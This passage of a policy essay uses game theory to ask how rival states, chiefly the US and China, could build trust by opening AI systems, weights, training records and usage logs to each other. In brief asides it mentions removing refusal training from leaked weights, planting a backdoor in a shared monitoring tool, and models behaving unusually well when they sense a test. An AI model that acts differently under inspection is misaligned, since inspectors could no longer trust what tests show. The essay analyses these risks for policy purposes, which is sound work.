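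Kydd answers the general objection by arguing that a state can reduce the stakes until they fall within the range that separates benign states from hostile ones. In his 2005 book, which Yoder and Haynes quote, he wrote that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The mathematics supports his claim that a suitable signal exists, but it is less help to a government that has to find one.

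Suppose trust is 10 percent and A aims for stakes of 0.22, inside the range of 0.20 to 0.25. If A misjudges the stakes by a fifth, they will actually be about 0.18 or 0.26, and the signal will fail. B also has to estimate A's trust before it can interpret what A has done, because the sacrifice that would deter a hostile A depends on how likely A thinks it is that B is benign. If A's trust were 15 percent, the range would be 0.30 to 0.43, and even a hostile A might accept stakes of 0.22.

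Stakes that are too low are more dangerous for B than stakes that are too high. If they are too low, B may trust a hostile state that has opened something it could easily spare. If they are too high, A keeps its systems closed and the two states remain as suspicious as before.

#### Opening in stages

States can also build trust in steps. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd, 2000) uses a game that can involve many players to formalise the common intuition that trust grows from small initial gestures. State A might let state B's testers spend a week with an older AI model, then a month with a current one, before letting them read training records and finally visit data centres. A would move to the next stage only if B had not abused the last one and had opened something comparable in return.

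The limits on the stakes also indicate how much more important each stage can be than the one before. When trust is at 10 percent, the next stage should be four to five times as important as the current one. At 20 percent, it should be 1.5 to 2.5 times as important, and at one third, no more than 1.5 times. The increases must get smaller as trust rises because a hostile state that expects to meet a benign rival has more reason to wait for a larger prize. Once trust passes one half, no stage can separate benign states from hostile ones if the next stage is more important.

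This calculation treats each pair of neighbouring stages as a separate game. A hostile state that looked further ahead would be even more willing to behave well for now. The last and largest stage is therefore the most dangerous, since a patient hostile state may have completed all the earlier ones.

Suppose four in five benign states and one in five hostile states would complete each stage. An observer who was initially 10 percent confident that a state was benign would become 31 percent confident after one stage, 64 percent after two and 88 percent after three. Confidence would rise this much only if each stage deterred most of the hostile states that completed the one before. If the stages are too similar, the same hostile states will complete all of them, and confidence will stay at 31 percent.

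Some kinds of access are easy to divide into stages. A can vary the age of the model, the number of questions testers may ask and the number of days they stay. Access to the weights is much harder to divide, because A cannot take back a full copy once B has it.

A also has to find out what B did with its access before raising the stakes. A may notice if B's testers attack a system during their visit, but it may not find out for years if they learn a training technique and use it in a secret laboratory at home. If A went ahead in the meantime, it would not know whether B had passed the previous test.

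### Starting with domestic policy

Governments can't always find a first step of the right size. Suppose the only available step is as important as the one that would follow, so *a* is 1. A benign state will then take it only if its trust is at least 25 percent. Below that level, two benign states will both refuse, and neither will learn that the other was willing to cooperate.

A state might be able to signal benign intent through domestic policy instead. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than foreign policy actions, such as arms reductions, for building trust between rivals (Penn State, *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*). Domestic policies can reveal something about a state's international intentions without giving an untrustworthy rival a chance to exploit that state.

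A small change to Kydd's game shows why. A state's payoff from cutting its army depends heavily on whether its rival does the same, while its payoff from reforming its welfare system hardly depends on the rival. Suppose that a share *w* of the first-round payoff is calculated as if the rival had cooperated, whatever the rival actually does. If the rival refuses, a benign state that cooperates now loses *a*(1 − 2*w*) instead of *a*, and this loss falls to zero when *w* reaches one half.

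A hostile state still loses *a*, because the policy goes against its own preferences. The lower limit on the stakes therefore stays where it was, while the upper limit rises. With trust at 10 percent, and with both states able to make such a choice, the range changes as follows:

| Share of the payoff that doesn't depend on the rival | Stakes that separate the types |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 to 0.25 |
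| 25% | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.20 to 2.50 |
| 50% | 0.20 or more |

A government that can adopt such a policy doesn't have to calculate the size of its gesture so carefully. It can start with a major reform, as Soviet leaders did in the late 1980s, even though an equally important arms agreement would have been too risky.

The reform must be one a hostile state would dislike, and which reforms qualify depends on what the rival fears. In May 1961, army officers led by Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea. Park had once had communist ties, and American intelligence could not rule out that he was still a communist agent. Washington withheld recognition and support while it waited to see what he would do. Park's government suppressed communists at home and began to modernise the economy. These measures were undemocratic, but they reassured American officials, and President Kennedy received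 Park at the White House later that year.

South Korea's new government moved first, knowing that the United States would not immediately reciprocate. It could take that risk because it wanted most of these policies anyway. This case resembles one-sided openness in AI more closely than Kydd's original game does, but it is easier than a case between two rivals because Park had little doubt that Washington would support an anti-communist government.

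Domestic AI rules could signal benign intent in this way only if they served the state's own interests whatever its rival did and a hostile state would dislike them. Few rules meet both conditions. Safety standards for medical AI protect patients whatever a rival does, but they would barely raise trust, because a hostile government wants safe hospitals too.

A law that forbade a state's own agencies to develop AI for cyberattacks would be much more informative, since a hostile state would have to give up its weapon. But the outcome for A would depend heavily on its rival, B. If B kept its own cyber weapons, A would have disarmed alone, and the law would carry the same risk as an arms reduction. Rules that delay the release of new models have a similar weakness, because a delay hurts A more if B uses the time to catch up.

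A more promising rule would require government agencies to report every software flaw their AI systems find to the company that can repair it. The repairs would protect A's own networks whatever B did. They would also protect B's networks wherever the two countries used the same software, so a hostile A would lose the ability to break in through those flaws. B would still need evidence that A was reporting every flaw, not only those it had no use for. A would therefore still need to be open, but only to a limited extent, since B could begin by comparing published repairs with the flaws its own systems had found.

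The content of the rules would also matter to Beijing. If Chinese leaders fear that American AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, as Brundage and Werner suggest they might, they would learn little about American intentions from laws on privacy or biased algorithms. Limits on using AI to destabilise foreign governments would address that fear more directly, though Beijing would struggle to check whether intelligence agencies obeyed them.

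A domestic rule could help build trust even if it didn't prove that a state was benign. Suppose 60 percent of benign states and 20 percent of hostile ones would adopt a particular rule. Seeing A adopt it would raise B's trust in A from 10 to 25 percent, which is just enough for a benign B to take a first step as important as the next one. A's trust in B would still be 10 percent, so a benign A would not take that first step until B had reassured it in turn.

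## What does a state pay when it opens its AI systems to a rival?

In the earlier example, a benign state lost 4 billion dollars by opening a military AI system, because some of its technology leaked. A real government would also have to consider whether the visit might make an attack easier, reduce sales for the country's companies or lose its leaders votes. Some of these losses are certain, while others depend on what the rival does with its access.

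### What the rival can take away

B's engineers may learn how A trains its models and use the same methods at home. They can also copy A's models without seeing the training. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies used paid subscriptions, cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries, and the agencies say distillation made their development much faster and cheaper. Martindale adds in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that it is hard to stop copiers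 from buying other people's conversations with a model.

Since B can already collect this much from outside, it would learn little more from a short, supervised test of a released model. A test of an unreleased model would reveal more, especially if the testers could read the model's step-by-step reasoning.

Visitors may also learn where A is vulnerable. Inspectors in a data centre could note its hardware and security systems, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Even a joint study of how AI might attack a power grid could require A to describe its own grid. If the two states build a monitoring tool together, B might also hide a backdoor in it and later use that to fake its own compliance.

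The model itself may also be useful as a weapon. A's flaw-finding system can search A's own networks as easily as anyone else's. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo this training. If B's testers use the model on A's computers, A can record their requests and cut them off, but it can't do either once B has a copy.

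Finally, B learns how strong A is, which can undo the benefit of openness. Suppose B is 60 percent sure that A is benign, and would gain 1 from cooperating with a benign A but lose 1 if A exploited it. B needs to be at least 50 percent sure to cooperate, so it does. A visit then makes B 80 percent sure, but also shows that A's systems are much more powerful than B thought, and that B would lose 5 if exploited. B now needs to be at least 83 percent sure, so it stops cooperating even though it trusts A more than before.

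If B instead learns that A lags behind and is weaker than B thought, B may press its demands while A cannot resist.

### Third countries, companies and voters

A third country or a criminal group might steal what A has shown to B. Suppose thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a model's weights from A and a 10 percent chance of stealing a copy from B. Once both states hold the weights, the chance of at least one theft rises from 5 to 14.5 percent.

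Promises that reassure B can also weaken A against others. Yoder observes that a leader who publicly adopts a pacifist ideology to reassure one rival would find it harder to act against a different, hostile state. Likewise, if A gave up using AI for cyberattacks to reassure B, it would also lack that weapon against a third country that attacked it.

Companies would bear much of the commercial loss. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put Microsoft's capital spending on AI at about 80 billion dollars in 2025 and said Alibaba planned to invest more than 53 billion dollars over three years. Companies have to earn this money back from customers, who may leave if a competitor can offer a similar model for less. The benefit of openness, a lower risk of conflict, goes to the whole country, so a company has little reason to open its systems unless the government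 compensates it.

Some companies are campaigning for the opposite policy. Anthropic has urged American policymakers to tighten controls on the computing power available to Chinese labs and to disrupt distillation. It also notes that many in Congress and the Trump administration have championed export controls. A president who invited Chinese engineers into an American lab would have to overcome this opposition, and might have to give up other plans to win enough support, even if the engineers learned nothing useful.

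### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave both better off. A state can ease its rival's fear of secret cheating by allowing inspections, so that fear doesn't fully explain the spending. But the information that shows a state is keeping an agreement may also help the rival attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

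An agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it. The security requirement is that monitoring must reveal so little militarily useful information that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than attack or build up its own arms.

Suppose A promises not to build AI for cyberattacks, and B monitors it. If we leave out the model's discount for later gains, A will not cheat secretly if:

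[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that B detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most that B can offer A for keeping its promise, *G* is what A would gain from a successful programme, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward A stands to lose multiplied by the chance that B finds out, and the right side is A's incentive to cheat.

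If *λ* is 20 percent, *S* is 10, *G* is 35 and *k* is 1, B must be able to detect at least half of all secret programmes. If success would bring A 45 instead of 35, B must be able to detect three quarters of them. The security requirement sets an upper limit on monitoring. If inspections that catch half of all secret programmes would also show B how to disable A's networks, no level of openness would be acceptable to both states.

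A state that only wants to raise its rival's trust can do so without meeting the transparency requirement. Coe and Vaynman focus on whether a state keeps an agreement, and with enough monitoring its type no longer matters. Anything the state shows can still be used against it, so the security requirement applies whether it wants to raise trust or show compliance.

The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look more closely and in more places. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. The trade-off is also worse when a state keeps other secrets in the same place. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned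 programmes by 1996, but because it obstructed inspectors, they could not reassure the world that it had.

Of the things a state can open, full weights and training records most clearly fail the security requirement. Weights give B a working copy of the system, and training records are close to a recipe for making another. Published rules for model behaviour are safe to share but show B very little. Summary test scores are fairly safe to share, but the methods behind them are more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues explain that testers use special techniques to get the best performance from a model, and B could use the same techniques to improve its own.

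Data-centre visits and access for testers could fall on either side, depending on the terms. A rival can already learn a good deal about a data centre from satellite images. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates a Chinese site's capacity from images of its rooftop cooling equipment. Letting inspectors count the chips would therefore reveal less than letting them study the locks, cables and security software.

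### Leaders and followers pay differently

The Chinese site, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

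The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Chan said the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the gap at three to six months, even though it assumed the United States had five times as much computing power. It pointed out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

With such a short lead, the United States has a lot to lose by revealing its methods. If it is four months ahead and a visit saves Chinese developers two months of work, half the lead is gone. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods on their own eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. China's shortage of chips offers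 some protection, since China could not make full use of methods that need enormous computing power, but methods that save computing power would be especially valuable to it.

Opening its AI systems would hurt China mainly by revealing weakness. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger's working chips are equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the true figure could plausibly be between 36,000 and 141,000. An inspection would reveal the number, which could hurt China whether it was low or high. Washington would learn from a low count that its export controls were working, and might tighten them after a high one. Similarly, according to Coe and Vaynman, Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars because they would have exposed its military weaknesses.

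Opening training records could do China more damage. In *AI*, a technology newsletter issue, Parekh (2026) describes how Chinese companies kept their models close to the best American ones by using smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026, Washington and the American labs moved to block all three. A Chinese company that opened its training records would show them which methods still worked.

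China may also have more secrets to protect at each site. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are riskier for a state that controls its press and keeps the relevant facilities in military hands, because inspectors could expose corruption, economic trouble or dissent.

Identical visits would therefore not require equal sacrifices from the two countries. If the United States and China each admitted ten of the other's engineers for a week, Washington might complain of stolen methods and Beijing of espionage, and each might believe it had given more than it received.

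### Four ways to pay

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts the costs of signals by whether a state pays now or later, and by whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. CSET's four kinds of signal come from this scheme. Openness can involve all four:

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost: B's engineers learn a training method from A's records | Reducible cost: A converts a military AI centre to commercial use, and earns the money back from foreign customers who would leave if it attacked |
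| It pays later | Instalment cost: A must host B's inspectors every three months for five years | Tied hands: A promises that B's testers may return, and its allies will end joint research if it turns them away |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. He estimates that keeping nuclear weapons at one European base costs about 260 million dollars a year, so upkeep can soon exceed the cost of construction.

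How much weight B should give a cost depends on whether A can still avoid it. Once B has learned a method, A can't take it back, so B can be sure that A has borne that cost. Promised instalments are less certain because A might cancel them. Suppose A promises 20 inspections over five years, each costing it 100 million dollars, for a total of 2 billion. If B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A will cancel the rest at the end of each year, it should expect A to pay only about 1.3 billion. Quek suggests that a state may need to tie its hands to make such instalments believable, for example by accepting a penalty for cancelling.

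The concept of reducible costs comes from the study of threats. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now but loses fewer people if war comes, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that a state recovers its money by showing restraint. They suggest escrow, in which a state deposits assets that it loses if it breaks its word.

### Why honest states pay too

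State A would suffer many of these losses whether it was benign or hostile, and Yoder thinks this is typical of reassurance. A state that wants to show it will fight can fortify a disputed border, and the fortifications will be useful if war comes. But a benign state that leaks its training methods to a rival gains only trust in return.

An equal exchange of access doesn't show that a state is benign. Yoder argues that an arms agreement is a believable signal only if it favours the receiving state, because a hostile state would gladly sign one that made it relatively stronger. Suppose A and B open their training records to each other, and each learns methods worth 3 billion dollars. A would like this bargain just as much if it were hostile. To show that it is benign, A would have to accept terms that a hostile state would reject, and those terms would probably leave A worse off even if it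 were benign.

A benign government has to decide how much of its own security and its companies' income to give up in order to be believed, without knowing whether the rival will respond.

### Two kinds of access compared

Suppose again that being trusted is worth 10 billion dollars to A, and that A thinks B is equally likely to be benign or hostile. A could let 20 of B's engineers test its flaw-finding system for two weeks on A's own computers, or it could give B a copy of the weights. A's officials might estimate the expected costs, in billions of dollars, as follows:

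| Cost to a benign A | Two weeks of testing | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked methods | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Exposed weaknesses | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Offensive use of the model | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Revealed lead | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Theft by third parties | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Lost sales | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Domestic opposition | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hosting and supervision | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 18.0 |

These figures are invented, but they show why a benign state might agree to the tests and still refuse to hand over the weights. It would lose much less from the tests than it would gain from being trusted, but its loss from handing over the weights would be almost twice that gain. Whether the tests would convince B depends on what a hostile A would lose by allowing them.

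The largest expected cost of handing over the weights is 5 billion dollars, from a 50 percent chance that B is hostile and would use the model to do 10 billion dollars' worth of damage. If A became 80 percent sure that B was benign, this cost would fall to 2 billion, and the expected cost of exposed weaknesses would fall from 2 billion to 0.8 billion. The total would still be 13.8 billion, because even a benign B would use A's methods to catch up, and thieves could still steal B's copy.

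A can also stop the tests. If B's engineers try to copy the system on the third day, A can send them home and avoid most of the remaining loss, whereas if A hands over the weights, it gives up everything on the first day. But A loses little from the tests only because they are short and supervised. If A gave the engineers remote access for a year, they could collect answers on the scale of the distillation campaigns.

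### Limiting the harm

A state could try to limit what it gives up by sharing only its safety methods. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

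The United States did not share the same technology with Pakistan. RAND reports that American officials feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had better control over them, which could increase the overall danger. A military that trusts its AI systems more may likewise use them for riskier tasks.

AI safety methods are also harder to separate from the technology they protect. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model American values or Communist Party ideology equally well. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could help a developer train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies that are short of chips.

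RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss non-technical matters, such as how to manage risks, when a model becomes too dangerous and how to report incidents. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's existing AI regulations required in some form when RAND wrote. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk it examined except privacy. But it used documents collected in April 2024, and Washington has since withdrawn the executive order that was one of its main American sources.

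Bucknall and colleagues see more room for technical cooperation, but they think rivals can work together more safely on shared protocols and ways to verify claims than on testing models or building joint infrastructure. Verification can be narrow. For instance, inspectors might confirm that A trained a model on a particular dataset without asking what else A used. The Open Skies Treaty limited aerial inspections in a similar way, allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution.

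Such limits protect A, but they can hide what B most needs to see. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons whatever its intentions were, so sharing the locks was weak evidence that it was benign. A hostile A would share safety advice for the same reason. To learn about A's intentions, B would need to see records of how A uses its flaw-finding system. A could show these records while keeping its training methods and weights secret.

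## Which disclosures would a hostile state avoid making?

Suppose state A offers to show its rival, state B, the records of how A uses its flaw-finding system. B learns something from the offer, since a hostile A might have kept the records closed, and may learn more from the records themselves. Openness is a signal of benign intent if a hostile state would lose more by it than a benign one would. It is also evidence of that intent if a hostile state's systems and records would look different on inspection.

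This distinction matters for how states design inspections. Many of A's losses come from what B's engineers learn by accident, such as training methods and weak points in A's networks. A tool that searched the records for attack plans and reported only whether it had found one would prevent those losses, but it would do so for a hostile A as well as a benign one.

Suppose being trusted is worth 10 billion dollars to A, and an ordinary inspection costs it 4 billion in leaked secrets, whether it is hostile or benign. If A is hostile, B's engineers have a 50 percent chance of finding its attack plan, which would cost A another 5 billion. A hostile A that admits the engineers can expect 5 billion from the chance of being trusted, less 2.5 billion for the risk of discovery and 4 billion for the leaks. That is a net loss of 1.5 billion, so it does better to refuse. A benign A gains 6 billion by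 agreeing, so B can trust any state that agrees, even before the engineers arrive.

If the tool stops the leaks, a hostile A can expect to gain 2.5 billion, so it agrees too. B now learns nothing from A's agreement, only from the result. If B's trust was 40 percent, a clean result raises it to 57 percent. To make hostile states refuse again, the tool would have to find more than two thirds of attack plans, compared with more than 40 percent for an ordinary inspection.

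A harmless inspection is still useful when an ordinary one would harm a benign state more than the resulting trust would help it, because without the harmless option no state would agree to be inspected. A benign state also has fewer reasons to refuse a harmless inspection, so B might learn more from a refusal.

### When silence looks guilty

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a sender who can prove any true claim will end up revealing everything. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts this result, which economists call unravelling.

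Suppose A spends part of its military AI budget on defence and the rest on preparing attacks. B thinks every split is equally likely. A gains 100 million dollars for each percentage point that B adds to its estimate of A's defensive share, and A can prove that share at no cost.

If no state revealed its share, B would assume that each spent 50 percent on defence. Every state above 50 percent would then gain by proving it. Once those states had done so, B would know that the silent ones were all below 50 percent and would assume they averaged 25 percent. States between 25 and 50 percent would then reveal their shares, which would lower B's estimate for the rest to 12.5 percent, and so on. In the end, only a state that spent nothing on defence would have no reason to reveal its share, so B could conclude that any silent state spent nothing on defence.

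If this worked for AI, a hostile state couldn't protect itself by staying silent. B wouldn't need to demand inspections, because almost every state would volunteer the proof.

### Why benign states stay silent too

*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives two standard reasons why unravelling may fail: disclosure can be costly, and the receiver may not know what the sender is able to disclose. Both reasons apply to AI.

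Unravelling can still happen when disclosure has a small cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full revelation remains possible if every sender does at least as well by disclosing, after the cost, as by being thought the worst type. AI disclosures will often fail this condition. In the earlier example, two weeks of testing cost a benign state 2.6 billion dollars. If proving the defensive share cost that much, a state that spent 20 percent on defence would pay 2.6 billion dollars to gain trust worth 2 billion.

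With that cost, every state that spends less than 52 percent of its budget on defence stays silent, and B assumes that a silent state spends 26 percent. Silence still makes B more suspicious, since B would otherwise have guessed 50 percent, but B can't tell a state that spends half its budget on defence from one that spends nothing on it. If disclosure cost 5 billion or more, no state would reveal its share. B also doesn't know how much disclosure would cost A, so if A refuses, B can't tell whether A is protecting trade secrets or hiding a plan.

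Withholding information can even be a sign of quality. Luca and Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, as described on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018). Bederson and colleagues found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. A school that is already widely admired may gain little by advertising its rank. But this gives the United States and China little excuse for withholding information, since neither can assume that the other already thinks well of it.

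Unravelling also fails when B doesn't know what evidence exists. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* cites a 1985 study by Dye, in which a sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose half of all governments have never measured how their AI budgets divide between defence and attack. Even if disclosure is free, a government that finds its defensive share is below about 41 percent does better by pretending it never measured. A government could similarly claim that the company running an AI system keeps no logs of its use.

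Unravelling may also fail because B's choices are too crude. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unravelling depends on a receiver that can adjust its response to every small improvement in its beliefs. Suppose B can only race or hold back, and holds back if it expects A to spend at least 60 percent on defence. Every state that spends more than 20 percent could then prove that it does and disclose nothing else. These states spend 60 percent on average, so B holds back. A state at 90 percent has no need to prove more, and a state at 30 percent can conceal its exact figure, which would have led B to race.

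### What it costs to hide a hostile plan

A rival can also learn from seeing no signs of a hostile plan. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others by continuing to appear cooperative, if a hostile plan would be hard for it to hide. Planning an attack requires many people and organisations to communicate, and outsiders may notice. A government can reduce that risk by watching its staff and restricting what they tell each other, but doing so is likely to make the plan worse.

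The mathematics is in Yoder and Spaniel's *Supplementary Appendix for "Costly Concealment"* (2022). A state that decides to exploit its rival chooses a level of secrecy, *s*, between 0 and 1. Without secrecy, the plan is worth 1. Secrecy reduces its value to 1 − *αs*, where *α* is the damage that secrecy does. The plan stays hidden with probability *s*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the transparency of the state's policymaking. If the rival discovers the plan, it contains the state and the plan yields nothing. If the rival cooperates whenever it sees no hostile sign, the average gain from a secret plan is:

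*s*(1 − *t*)(1 − *αs*)

The plotting state's average gain is largest when *s* is 1/(2*α*), as long as *α* is at least one half. The state then gives up half the value of its plan to keep it secret, and its average gain is (1 − *t*)/(4*α*).

Each state also has its own cost of exploiting others, which is higher for more benign states. It weighs this cost and the gain from plotting against *q*, what it loses by leaving things as they are. Suppose *α* is 1, *q* is 0.4, states' costs range evenly from 0 to 1, and containing a state costs the rival 0.1. The model then gives these results, with the gain in the last column shown before the state's own cost:

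| Transparency (*t*) | Rival's response when it sees no hostile sign | Chance that a state showing no sign is plotting | Average gain from a secret plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Contains the state anyway | 21% | 0 |
| 0.5 | Cooperates four times in five | 20% | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | Cooperates | 12% | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | Cooperates | 4% | 0.025 |

When transparency is high, a peaceful appearance is good evidence of benign intent. But a hostile state gains more from moderate transparency (0.5) than from low transparency (0.2). If it could hide almost anything, its rival would assume the worst and contain it. Moderate transparency makes the rival willing to cooperate while leaving the state a fair chance of concealing its plan. A hostile state might therefore welcome some scrutiny, so A's acceptance of a few limited visits doesn't prove to B that A is benign.

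#### Germany in July 1914

Yoder and Spaniel illustrate their argument with Germany's attempts to reassure other powers in July 1914, after the assassination of Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. According to *Towards a New Consensus?*, the Kaiser and his ministers gave Austria-Hungary a "blank cheque" on 6 July, although they seemed fully aware that Russia might intervene. Zagare writes in *After Sarajevo* that with this promise of unconditional support, Germany ceded control of an important part of its foreign policy to a lesser power.

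The crisis then seemed to subside, in what the historian Graydon Tunstall calls a "period of deception". Austria did not deliver its ultimatum to Serbia until 23 July.

Yoder and Spaniel's model suggests why such a lull could reassure other governments and why maintaining it put Austria and Germany at a disadvantage. A government that wants to look peaceful cannot openly mobilise its army or prepare the public for war. By waiting, the two countries also gave up the chance of a quick strike while Europe was still shocked by the assassination.

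Any government that took the calm as a sign of peace was wrong. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) calls the policy of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, a calculated risk, and a leader willing to take such a risk may also accept the disadvantages of hiding it. Such mistakes are also possible in the model, where about one in eight states that show no hostile sign is plotting even at a transparency of 0.7.

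#### Hiding a large AI project

A secret programme to train a large AI model would be hard to hide because it needs many chips, much electricity and a large skilled staff. If each person who knows about it has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 percent with 1,000 people and 2 percent with 20. The government could divide the staff into groups that may not share information, ban them from publishing and keep them off commercial cloud services. These measures would slow the research, and a hostile state might fall behind rivals that worked more openly.

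Misusing a finished model takes far fewer people than secretly training a new one. Twenty officers could use A's flaw-finding system to collect flaws for an attack, working in the same building and on the same chips as the team that repairs A's networks. The absence of hostile signs is therefore better evidence against a secret training programme than against secret use of an existing model. It will become weaker evidence against both if AI agents take over work that now requires engineers, because fewer people will know what the project is for.

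Secrecy doesn't always make research worse. *Secret Innovation* describes managers who choose not to monitor controversial work because they would have to shut it down if they knew what it involved. They can still benefit if a pilot project shows promise. A small team testing a new form of cyberattack could keep working this way, but a new data centre would be hard for a manager to overlook.

A state can make its own plans harder to hide without showing its rival anything. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States stop using an exemption that restricts knowledge of some highly secret weapons programmes to a few members and staff of congressional committees. They also propose tightening the exceptions that let a president tell only a small group of congressional leaders about a covert action. They mainly want more oversight and greater political consequences for breaking promises. In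 Yoder and Spaniel's model, these changes would also raise *t*, since a hostile president would have to tell more people about a planned attack. Patell and Guest warn that changing the rules for secret weapons could backfire by suggesting that new AI weapons are coming.

### What a hostile state would lose by each kind of openness

When a state offers to open its AI systems to a rival, the rival should judge the offer by what the state would lose only if it were hostile. Leaked methods and lost sales don't count, because a benign state would suffer those losses too.

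| What A opens | What only a hostile A would lose | How it could avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for model behaviour | Almost nothing | Exempt the versions its military uses |
| Weights, released to everyone | Surprise, if it planned to attack with that model | Release a different model |
| Access for B's testers | Secrecy about hostile behaviour trained into the system | Prepare a clean version for the tests |
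| Training records | Secrecy about what it trained the system to do | Remove or forge the incriminating parts |
| Data-centre visits | Secrecy about undeclared computing power | Use a site that B doesn't know about |
| Records of use | The flaws it has saved for an attack | Keep a second set of records |

Published rules are the easiest disclosure for a hostile state to make. Patell and Guest propose that the rules for American models require them to respect other countries' sovereignty, in line with existing US pledges in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué. They think such a rule would be a signal even if American officials could easily get around it. But a hostile government could publish the rule for the model it sells to the public and give its cyber forces a version without it.

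A hostile state would find the rule harder to accept if it also covered the government's own models. Patell and Guest suggest auditing every case in which a government removes such a safeguard, limiting who may use the altered model, and changing the rules through a public process. To exempt its own models, a hostile state would have to break these procedures or leave a record. Spending money on making models obey their rules would be weaker evidence of benign intent, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

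Tests by B's engineers show what a system can do more clearly than what A wants to do with it. The engineers might discover that A had trained the system on detailed plans of B's power grid, which would be hard to explain. But a hostile A would have removed that training from the version it showed them, especially if it had chosen the model and had a month to prepare. It would be more reluctant to let B choose the model and arrive at a day's notice. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models often identify their situation as a possible test, so the system may also behave unusually well for B's engineers.

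Training records are harder to falsify because they have to be consistent with each other. A hostile A that deleted a month of cyberattack training would need to explain how it used that month's computing power. A benign A also has reasons to refuse to share its records, because they contain nearly everything B would need to reproduce the model. B would learn more by asking for something a benign A could safely show, such as proof that the training data contained nothing about B's infrastructure.

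Visits to data centres reveal little about what the chips are doing, since a rack training a medical model looks like one training a weapon. Visits are more useful for checking A's claims about how much computing power it has. If A declares 100,000 chips and inspectors count 150,000, they can ask A to explain the other 50,000. A hostile A with a secret programme would want to avoid a complete count, but it could give a tour of one building without revealing the programme.

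Records of how A has used its AI systems would best distinguish a benign A from a hostile one, at least in principle. If a benign A has already reported every flaw its systems found to the company that could repair it, the records would give B little to use against A. If a hostile A has saved 40 flaws in B's networks for an attack, the records would reveal its plan and let B repair them all. But even a benign A might refuse to share the records, because its intelligence service may have kept a few flaws for spying, as many governments' services do. B could make its request easier to accept by asking only about flaws in power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems.

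### Chinese open weights and ambiguous motives

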